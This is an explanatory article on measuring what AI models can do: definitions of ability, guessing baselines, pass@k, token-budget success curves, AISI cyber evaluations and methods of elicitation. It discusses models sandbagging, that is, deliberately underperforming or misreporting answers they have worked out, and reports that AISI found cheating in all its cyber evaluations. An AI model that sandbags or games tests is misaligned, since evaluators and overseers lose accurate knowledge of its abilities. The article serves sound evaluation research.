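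Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with a model that training has made incapable of trying. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it has the ability. Philosophers know the same problem from human cases, such as someone who could dance but becomes too nervous whenever she tries. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible repair, requiring that the model have some available action that would lead to success. For a language model, they measure availability by how likely the model is to produce suitable text.

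The behavioural test has a gap that matters for sandbagging. A model that adds correctly but then reports a number one too high would answer 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the user phrased the question. Under the test, it counts as trying to add and failing every time, although it has worked out the sum. Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one way to apply their definition, and they expect that some cases will require examining the model's internal workings.

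### Where the model ends

The analysis must also separate the model from the conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They treat the rest as background conditions, including the prompt, the scaffold, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and the sampling procedure that uses the scores to pick the next token.

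Their reason is that evaluators already vary these things while testing what they call the same model. For example, changing how text is split into tokens has improved language models' scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. It would be strange to say that the model gained an ability when only the tokenizer changed. If every evaluation held some feature fixed, Harding and Sharadin would count it as part of the model. They admit that the boundary is largely a convention and would treat a very complex scaffold as creating a new model.

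This convention is useful in practice because it separates what a product can do from what the model inside it can do. If a company adds a filter that blocks every harmful answer, the product can no longer give one, but the model still can, and someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter.

Fine-tuning changes the core function, so Harding and Sharadin say it produces a different model. They still accept it as indirect evidence about the original, because a model that learns a task with very little compute compared with its original training probably had the ability already. They also suggest using the amount of compute as a measure of how hard the ability is to elicit. An evaluator can therefore list fine-tuning among the allowed procedures and count it toward the one-off budget, but should then report what the model can do "with up to this much training". That claim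 leaves open whether the training created the ability.

Harding and Sharadin set no limit on the resources needed to meet the conditions, so under their definition a model has a capability even if finding the right prompt would take a thousand people a century. The budget in the five-part claim excludes such cases.

### What a model can say and what its probabilities contain

Any procedure that reads a model's probabilities can find things that the model's answers don't show. In *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, Hongler and Emil (2025) define a model's explicit knowledge as the set of questions it answers correctly with reasonably high probability when sampled, such as how many legs an ant has. They define its implicit knowledge as everything an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to texts.

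The 2025 definition has odd results because it puts no limit on computation. If a model can recognise legal chess moves, its implicit knowledge includes perfect chess, because an algorithm could use the model to search through every possible game. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of knowledge a fixed computation budget. Explicit knowledge is what sampling from well-chosen prompts reliably yields within the budget, and implicit knowledge is what any algorithm with access to the model's probabilities can work out within it. Despite its name, this implicit knowledge is closer to the logicians' algorithmic knowledge than to their implicit knowledge, which has no budget. It still differs from algorithmic knowledge because the algorithm can come from outside the model.

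Their basic example is the log-likelihood of a text, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce it. For a continuation x of T tokens after a context c, it is the sum of one term per token:

log P(x | c) = log P(x₁ | c) + log P(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log P(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose x has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half. Someone with access to the probabilities can add their base-2 logarithms to get −20, so the probability of the whole text is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Someone who can only sample continuations would need about 1/P samples on average, here 1,048,576, to see the text once, and around a hundred times as many to estimate its probability to within about 10%. Seeing a text of 40 such tokens once would take about 1.1 trillion samples on average. The model also generally can't state the correct probability when asked.

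The same gap can affect ordinary questions, even though few evaluators need to know the likelihood of a particular text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, compared prompting with direct probability measurement on six models from OpenAI and Google. In one task, the models chose between "arrow" and "interview" to complete "The archer released the". Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of the two words directly, and also asked the models in several ways which word was more likely to come next. Across four tasks, the direct method did best except in a few cases in the tasks about single words. The models' answers also agreed less with their probabilities as the questions moved further from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks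 the relevant linguistic knowledge.

That was in 2023, with models that are now very old and prompts without worked examples, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The problem persists, though. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports the failure even though its prompts presented the answers in both orders to prevent a habit of choosing the first option from distorting the result. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) mostly avoids asking models about grammar, partly because small models without instruction training may be unable to answer questions at all.

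Evaluating a model by its token probabilities has limits too. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studies sentences in which "he" could refer to either John or Bill. The word "he" has the same probability whichever man it refers to, so the only way to find out which reading a model favours is to ask it. Researchers can also lose access to these probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its models.

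Some of what a model knows does not show up even in its output probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier to pick out right answers from the models' internal activity. They measured knowledge by how often a right answer ranked above a wrong one. By that measure, the classifier found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method that used only probabilities. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

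This is strong evidence that sampling can miss stored facts, but it supports a fairly narrow capability claim. In those cases Gekhman and colleagues had to add the right answer to the list themselves, and someone who did not know the answer could do that only by listing plausible candidates. For that prompt, it is true that "the model can recognise the answer, given access to its internal activity" but false that "the model can produce the answer within 1,000 attempts". Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or context might bring out such facts, in which case nobody would need to look inside the model.

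### Crediting the model and not the search

The 2026 definition of implicit knowledge is also too broad. A program with access to a model's probabilities can ignore them and multiply two 20-digit numbers by the usual method. Under the definition, the product would then be implicit knowledge of every language model, even one that cannot count.

A search can also succeed without the model contributing anything. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes. Someone who tries them in random order without repeating any will open it within 10,000 tries, and after about 5,000 on average. If a language model that knows nothing about the lock supplies the random codes, it satisfies the claim "the model can open the lock within 10,000 tries". The success comes from repeated tries and from the lock, which shows when a code is right. The claim therefore also depends on whether a user's attempts would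 get such feedback.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found a similar case in a mathematics benchmark. Researchers often measure a model's performance over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In one set of probability problems, the correct answers took only 30 different values. A model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. But someone guessing at random among those 30 values would solve about 97% of the problems with 100 attempts at each.

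Choosing tasks that are hard to pass by guessing removes the worst cases. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a training method for reasoning, excludes purely multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparison for this reason. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) scores benchmarks from 0 to 3 for how easily an agent could pass by guessing, and treats a 10% expected pass rate from uninformed guessing as a moderate problem.

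Dragoi and colleagues prefer to require reliability. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Suppose model A has a 50% chance on every problem, while model B always solves half the problems and never the others. Both succeed on half of their attempts. With ten attempts at each problem, A solves 99.9% of them at least once and B still solves 50%. At τ = 0.8, A's score falls to zero while B's stays at 50%. On five harder sets of mathematics problems, the untrained starting model solved about 15% of problems at τ = 0.2 but only 1% at τ = 0.8. The best of its trained versions solved 34% and 23%.

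A high threshold excludes lucky guessers, but it also excludes models that give real help. Suppose a model has learned that people like to use birthdays as codes and finds the right one on 1% of its guesses. The model is unreliable, but it needs only about 100 guesses on average, whereas random guessing with repeats needs 10,000. In terms of usable information, identifying the right code takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits, and the model supplies half of them. When a checker can reject wrong answers with little effort, evaluators should therefore compare the success rate with chance as well as with a fixed threshold.

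Complexity theorists have met the same difficulty. Philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as playing chess if someone suitably translated the movement of the water into chess moves. Aaronson replies that the translation would have to do all the computation needed to choose the moves. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) explains his argument as showing that there is probably an equally good chess program that never consults the waterfall. When complexity theorists show that one problem can be solved with the help of another, they avoid this difficulty by allowing only translation methods that they know or believe to be too weak to solve the first problem alone.

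An evaluator can rarely prove that a search procedure is too weak to solve a task without the model, but they can replace the model with something worse and run the same procedure on the same budget. Random proposals are the simplest replacement. They work well for the lock but are much less useful for writing software. The chance of producing a particular 100-token program at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one in 10⁵⁰⁰, so nearly any model will do better. Drawing only from valid programs would make the baseline harder to beat, but it would also build some knowledge of programming into the random generator.

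Replacing the model with a weaker one is usually more informative. If the weaker model does just as well, the stronger one has added little, though both may have the ability. The evaluator must also decide what "the same budget" means. Twenty dollars may buy ten times as many attempts from a cheaper model, so comparing the models at equal cost can give a different result from comparing them at equal numbers of attempts, and it is safer to report both.

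When elicitation involves training, an untrained network with the same design can serve as the control. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) kept the inner weights of such networks random and trained only the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back. The networks still learned to perform four algorithmic tasks perfectly. An evaluator who trained the same layers in a pretrained model and saw the same success would therefore be wrong to credit the model's earlier training. The control is less informative when the random network fails and the pretrained model succeeds, because this shows only that the earlier training helped somehow, perhaps by providing a general grasp of language rather than the ability itself.

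*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied systems that have a language model repeatedly improve computer programs, using nine mathematical problems as tests. On a budget of $20 per problem, simply asking the model for many independent programs matched or beat one of these systems, ShinkaEvolve, on four problems. A method that also showed the model some of its earlier working programs did so on six. The more elaborate search therefore seemed to contribute little, but *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) later found that the simple methods did worse than such systems on all three kinds of problem it tested.

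Gideoni and colleagues also measured how much the human set-up contributed. With a prompt full of expert hints about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve matched the best earlier result in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in only one of three. On another problem, where lower numbers are better, searching had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482. Comparing two models that both received the better formulation would not show that people supplied most of the improvement. The evaluator has to record such hints and reformulations as part of the elicitation, and rerun the test without them where possible.

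How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about what a model can do or what a person can do with it, a distinction Harding and Sharadin draw. A thief with time for 10,000 tries can open the lock whether the codes come from a language model or a pair of dice. That is reason enough for the lock's owner to buy a better one, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how many fewer tries the thief would need with it.

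## Setting the compute budget and reading the success curve

Testing a model across a range of token budgets gives a success curve, which makes it easier to judge how much of a failure is due to the limit. A single score at the budget set for a claim would not show whether more tokens would have changed the result, as they did for the power converters.

An evaluator can measure the success curve at every budget up to a high cap with one experiment, by running many trajectories (complete attempts, with all their reasoning and tool calls) under that cap and recording how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded. The cumulative success rate at t tokens is the share of all trajectories that had succeeded by then. Suppose ten trajectories have a cap of 10 million tokens and four succeed, at 0.5, 2, 4 and 9 million. The curve reaches 10% at 1 million tokens, 30% at 5 million and 40% at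 10 million.

To check whether a curve is still rising when the tokens run out, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the cap:

slope = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate in percent. Dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) converts the gain from the last doubling into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, the last doubling added 10 points, so the slope is about 33. They count a curve as nearly flat if its slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. In a small test, chance can easily determine whether a curve counts as nearly flat. With 12 tasks and ten trajectories on each, a single success during the last doubling gives a slope of 2.8.

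This kind of curve can never fall, because a trajectory keeps its credit once it has produced a correct answer. It shows whether a model can find an answer, but hides cases where the model finds the answer and then abandons it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates were lower on most of their benchmarks. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured accuracy separately at 32 budgets of up to 16,000 tokens, so its curves could fall. Two fairly small open models did best on competition mathematics at about 12,000 tokens and got worse with larger budgets.

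Using long runs to estimate success at small budgets also assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, but a model told its limit may work faster. Comparing models requires the whole curve too. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the curves of different models cross, so the best model at one budget may not be the best at another.

### Repeated attempts

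If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is only about 9.5% in 100 attempts, and it takes about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%. An evaluator who tries such a task 100 times will probably see no successes, while a user who makes thousands of attempts will probably get at least one.

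The evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. With b attempts and s successes, the standard estimate is 1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With one success in ten attempts, half of the groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead would give 41%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard estimate needs at least k attempts at each task.

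Calculating pass@k from a benchmark's average p can badly overstate how much extra attempts help. A model that always solves some tasks and never solves the rest gains nothing from more attempts. Real benchmarks show some of this pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a model on the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

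### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran three generations of Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other.

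Each model made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model could submit answers repeatedly but received only confirmation that each answer had been saved. In the other, it also received feedback on whether the answer was correct (or, on a medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity data came only from runs with feedback. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary written by the model, so that an attempt could run longer than the text the model can process at once.

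The table compares typical budgets in published evaluations with the caps in this experiment. The gains are averages over the six models and both conditions. The gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated here from those averages, adjusts for some caps being much further above the typical budget than others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the cap |
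|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 12 hard mathematics problems | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| TerminalBench, 86 command-line tasks | Up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 100 software repairs | Up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 | Some |
| HealthBench, 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
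| Cyber puzzles, 71 tasks | – | 50M | – | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones, one simulated network attack | – | 100M | – | – | Three of five |

TerminalBench and FrontierMath improved at similar rates per tenfold increase in budget. TerminalBench's total gain looks negligible by comparison because its budget was capped at only 1.4 times the top of the typical range. McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, as having little room for improvement beyond typical budgets, but that description fits SWE-Bench Pro much better. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by about 10 points either side of the average.

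Being told whether an answer was correct made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points to the success rate with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. A user who cannot check answers should expect results closer to those without feedback.

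A model's success rate on ten tasks can rise from 20% to 40% because it now always solves four tasks instead of two, or because it now always solves four tasks that it used to solve half the time. McFadyen and colleagues therefore separate reach (the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two trajectories), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs to solve them). They left out The Last Ones, which is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six remaining benchmarks, were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and used fewer tokens on four.

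Reach matters most for a claim that a model cannot do a task. Requiring two successes prevents a single lucky success from counting, but it also makes the measure conservative. A model that solves a task one time in ten has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten trajectories.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

Evaluators can use a budget of 10 million tokens serially, on one long trajectory, or in parallel, on several independent ones, such as ten of 1 million tokens each. A long trajectory leaves room to explore, test and repair. Parallel attempts help when the model tends to commit to a bad approach early, because each attempt starts fresh. But if a task takes at least 3 million tokens of continuous work, no number of 1-million-token attempts will solve it.

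McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts at the same total budget, and the short attempts did better on average on all five benchmarks. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three. On those three, the short attempts did better only when the total budget was near the cap. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

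These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, so they assume that someone can recognise the right answer. They are also sensitive to grading errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AI grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check, which is too few to matter. The HealthBench grader was much noisier, scoring answers too low about as often as too high. Taking the best of ten attempts favours those graded too generously, so part of the HealthBench gain may be noise. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of a best-of-ten score.

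### Cyber tasks and human working time

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

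In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect of a larger token budget as a change in time horizon. Here, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

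The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. AISI normally keeps the 2.5-million limit so that results stay comparable over time, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite, so it mainly indicates that the tasks have become too short.

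The Last Ones is a longer test in which an agent must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At a typical limit of a few million, every model would have failed, and an evaluator could have concluded that none had the ability.

The July post also reports larger gains than McFadyen and colleagues do, although it draws on the same research. It reports gains of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million. The results differ on the two software benchmarks because McFadyen and colleagues measure gains from starting budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, when the models had already made most of their gains.

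That explanation can't be right for Humanity's Last Exam. The post's range of 1 million to 5 million tokens lies inside the paper's range of 64,000 to 5 million, and a cumulative curve never falls, so the post's gain in points can't be larger than the paper's. AISI may have averaged over different models or reported a relative increase. A rise from 41% to 50%, for example, is 9 points but a 22% relative increase.

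AISI also compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens = a × (human time)ᵇ

The fitted exponent b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if b is 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

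AISI summarises the pattern as thousands of tokens for a task that takes a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is a steeper rise than its own exponent implies. Even with b = 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the summary suggests about 1,000 times as many. Individual tasks can also be far from the trend. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt, using at most 2.5 million tokens each.

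The data are also biased because they omit any task that no agent solved within the cap, since such a task has no token count. The long tasks in the data are therefore the ones that agents solved with relatively few tokens. Human times are also uncertain. An earlier AISI study put the network attack at 14 hours of expert work, while the July post gives roughly 20.

### Real and false plateaus

A flat curve can mean that more computation does not help, either because the model lacks a fact it needs or because the task takes little reasoning. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a larger token budget did not improve performance, and sometimes reduced it, on a test of understanding real-world images. In *FutureSim* (2026), which tests forecasts of world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased, but its highest setting was no better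 than the second-highest.

A curve can also flatten because a model is already near the maximum score. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low level, while Mythos Preview levelled off when it was already completing most of the attack.

Other plateaus come from the set-up. The agent may lose track of what it has found when the scaffold shortens its history, or it may have no way to find out that its answer is wrong. A run may also hit a limit on time or on turns (rounds of model output and tool use) long before it uses up its tokens. These limits often go unreported. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on their benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit.

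Their own experiment shows how such a rule can affect a curve. To save tokens, they ended a trajectory when an AI judge decided the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. On HealthBench, this rule ended at least 99.5% of trajectories. A run that has ended can't add to the curve, so the flat line up to 10 million tokens mostly covers budgets the models never used. The models may well have had no better answers, but the experiment can't establish that. A plot of how many runs were still active at each budget would show this problem.

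Agents can reach the same step limit for different reasons. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), agents answered 200 questions using a chemistry simulator, with at most 24 steps per question. The strongest agents reached the limit in over 60% of their failures, but they had already settled on an answer. Gemini Flash 3, a weaker model, reached it on 117 questions without giving a final answer. More steps might have helped Gemini Flash 3, but they could have helped the stronger agents only if those agents had reconsidered their answers.

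The signs and tests below can help separate the explanations.

| Possible cause of a plateau | What the transcripts show | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Turn or time limit | Failures end at the same turn or time, with tokens left | Raise that limit alone |
| Lost context | The agent repeats work or forgets earlier findings | Let it keep notes in a file, or shorten its history less often |
| Missing feedback | The agent keeps resubmitting a wrong answer | Add any checks that a real user would have |
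| Stopping early | Runs end voluntarily with much of the budget unused | Tell the agent to continue or start again |
| A real limit under this set-up | The agent keeps trying different things without progress | Change the elicitation method, since more tokens are unlikely to help |

When runs stop at different points, counting every stopped run as a failure makes the curve too low. Statisticians call a run "censored" if it ended before anyone could see whether it would succeed. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study early, and often handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method. Suppose two of ten runs succeed at 1 million tokens, a time limit stops three at 2 million, and one of the remaining five succeeds at 4 million. The simple success rate is 30%. With the Kaplan–Meier method, 80% of runs had not succeeded after 1 million tokens, and the success at 4 million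 reduces that share by a fifth, to 64%. The estimated success rate is therefore 36%.

This estimate assumes that the three stopped runs would have done as well as the ones that continued. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accepts that assumption for step limits fixed in advance, but not for runs that ended because the software could not read the model's output, since ending that way may be related to the run's chance of success. *PhAIL* (2026), a robotics benchmark, likewise treats timeouts as censored but hard failures as runs that would never have succeeded. If an evaluator stops runs because they look stuck, the method will overestimate success.

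### Choosing a budget and deciding when to stop

The budget in the claim comes first. If the claim is about a criminal group that could spend $1,000 on each task, and the evaluator can afford that too, the cap should be whatever $1,000 buys. If the evaluator can't afford it, or the claim has no natural limit, human working time gives a starting point:

1. Collect tasks of the same kind that the model already solves, with the human time and the tokens used for each.
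2. Extrapolate to the human time of the target task. Suppose successful runs on one-hour tasks typically used 1 million tokens and at most 4 million. With an exponent of 1, an eight-hour task would typically need 8 million and at most 32 million. With an exponent of 0.7, the figures are about 4 million and 17 million.
3. Take the highest figure and double it, here to 64 million, so that the curve has room to level off. Set the turn and time limits high enough that tokens run out first.
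4. Run the hardest tasks several times and check the slope, the reach and the way each run ended. If success is still rising, double the cap again. If the curve is flat, test the false explanations before accepting it.
5. Stop when a further doubling adds no newly solved tasks and the transcripts show that the model used the extra tokens for real attempts. If the money runs out first, report the result as a lower bound and limit any negative claim to the budget tested.

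AISI is developing a similar rule, which it calls a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether a model's performance has stopped improving. A flat stretch in the curve is weaker evidence when the test has few long tasks, because the model may succeed at another task with a budget just above the cap.

Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, or the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 20 attempts at a small cap cost $20 and produce one success, 20 at a medium cap cost $60 and produce six, and 20 at a large cap cost $140 and produce seven. The cost per success is $20, then $10, then $20. AISI suggests looking for the budget where this figure is lowest. That works for someone who wants successes cheaply, but it is a poor stopping rule for a claim that a model cannot do something, because the additional success at the large cap may be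 the first on a dangerous task.

Evaluators can save money more safely by cutting repeats than by shortening each run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that stops repeating a test when the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The program cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores, although the saving depends on how many runs the evaluator had planned. It requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%, where one rare success could change the conclusion. AISI tested it on public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing, whose tasks are much shorter than an attack on a company network.

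Successes late in a run also need checking, because a longer run gives an agent more time to find a flaw in the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a curve rises near the cap, someone should read the transcripts of the successes behind the rise.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Evaluators want to predict results at large compute budgets from results at small ones. AISI still listed how to do this as an open question in July 2026, but partial methods exist.

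Kazdan and colleagues forecast pass@k for large k from far fewer attempts. The usual approach fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales and extends it. They object that a power law may not fit and often appears only at large k, and that points calculated from the same attempts are not independent. They instead estimate how the success probability p varies across tasks, using beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, and then average pass@k over that distribution. They also make more attempts at the hardest tasks, because whether an easy task has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per attempt hardly affects pass@k once k is in the hundreds.

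At the same average success rate, repeated attempts solve fewer tasks when difficulty varies more. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every task, 100 attempts per task solve about 63% of the tasks. If that chance averages 1% but varies across tasks according to a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, they solve about 50%. Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against 10,000 attempts at each problem and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods.

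However, their model assumes that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is above zero for every task, so it predicts that the AI system will solve every task given enough attempts. It can estimate how soon rare successes will appear, but it cannot show that an ability is absent. It also covers only independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its earlier mistakes.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) describes a method for predicting an upper limit on the number of steps an agent will need to succeed in a single long run. The limits are meant to be high enough for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. Users often stop a run before it reaches the limit, which leaves the prediction unchecked, so the method continues a random sample of the stopped runs. If it continues one in four, each limit that proves too low counts four times,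 to account for similar errors in the runs it did not continue. In tests that included software engineering, the limits were tighter than those of a simpler method and held for a share of tasks closer to the target.

Evaluators could use the same idea by continuing a random sample of the runs that reached a cap. Continuing only promising runs would make the other runs look better than they are. But the method can't fix a forecast when the agent lacks the ability. If the agent would never solve more than a tenth of the tasks, no finite limits can be right for 90% of them.

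Testing shorter versions of a task takes even less compute, but it can make the forecast too optimistic. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps on the same problem, and accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of data in the prompt. Multiplying success rates from short tasks would therefore overestimate success on the long one, even if the long task contained only steps that the model could already do.

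## Choosing elicitation methods and testing them on models with a known hidden ability

When extra tokens stop helping, an evaluator can still change the prompt, the tools or the model itself. The table lists the main ways to do this, roughly in order of increasing compute and effort.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Failures it can fix | Failures it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and worked examples | Permission to send text | Misread instructions, wrong answer format, some refusals | Missing tools, missing facts, underperformance that no tried prompt removes |
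| Tools and scaffolds | Engineering time and a safe place to run the model's actions | Lost context, missing feedback, calculations the model can't do alone | Refusals and most sandbagging |
| Steering of internal activations | The weights, and examples of the model doing well | Underperformance that depends on a simple internal signal | Missing skills, underperformance spread through the whole computation |
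| Supervised fine-tuning | Training access and correct demonstrations | Refusals, wrong format, many kinds of trained-in underperformance | Tasks that nobody can demonstrate |
| Reinforcement learning | Training access, a reliable grader and at least occasional success | Poor strategies, including on tasks without demonstrations | Tasks on which every training attempt fails |

A prompt can explain the format, ask for step-by-step reasoning or show a few solved examples. In a variant called prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The effects are hard to predict, so if one prompt fails, the evaluator learns little about whether another would work. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, prompted four open models to give wrong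 answers and then tried to undo the effect. On a broad set of exam questions, five worked examples raised one model's accuracy from about 27% to 73% and lowered another's from about 24% to 16%.

Tools and scaffolds take more work but don't require access to the weights. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions command lines, internet access, programs that pick the best of several answers, and groups of model instances that criticise each other's work. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much further engineering would achieve. An evaluator can roughly estimate this by recording the score as the work proceeds. If the score is 20% after ten staff hours, 32% after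 twenty and 33% after forty, more work on the same scaffold will probably add little.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Typically, the evaluator records activations when the model does a task well and when it does the task badly, averages each set, subtracts the bad average from the good one, and adds a multiple of that difference to the model's activations. This requires examples of the model doing well, which are hard to get from a model that always fails.

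Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct answers, so someone has to supply them. Anti-refusal training, a related method, needs only examples of a model complying with requests, not expert solutions to the task.

Reinforcement learning uses a grader instead of demonstrations. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a training round of 640 attempts has only a 6% chance of containing any successes. Both forms of training may also add an ability the model lacked, so evaluators need to check for that separately.

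### A protocol for elicitation experiments

Evaluators at UK AISI used to run these experiments in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. The institute therefore wrote a checklist of good practice. In the order in which an evaluator would need them, its main steps are:

1. Establish a baseline, so that there is a score to compare with the score after elicitation.
2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment calls for.
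3. Run a pilot study.
4. Look for egregious failures, fix them, and check that the model has suitable tools and uses them properly.
5. Work through the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning.
6. Keep information about the test tasks out of the development work, and allow for differences between the development tasks and the test tasks.
7. Report the results in a standard format, including methods that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

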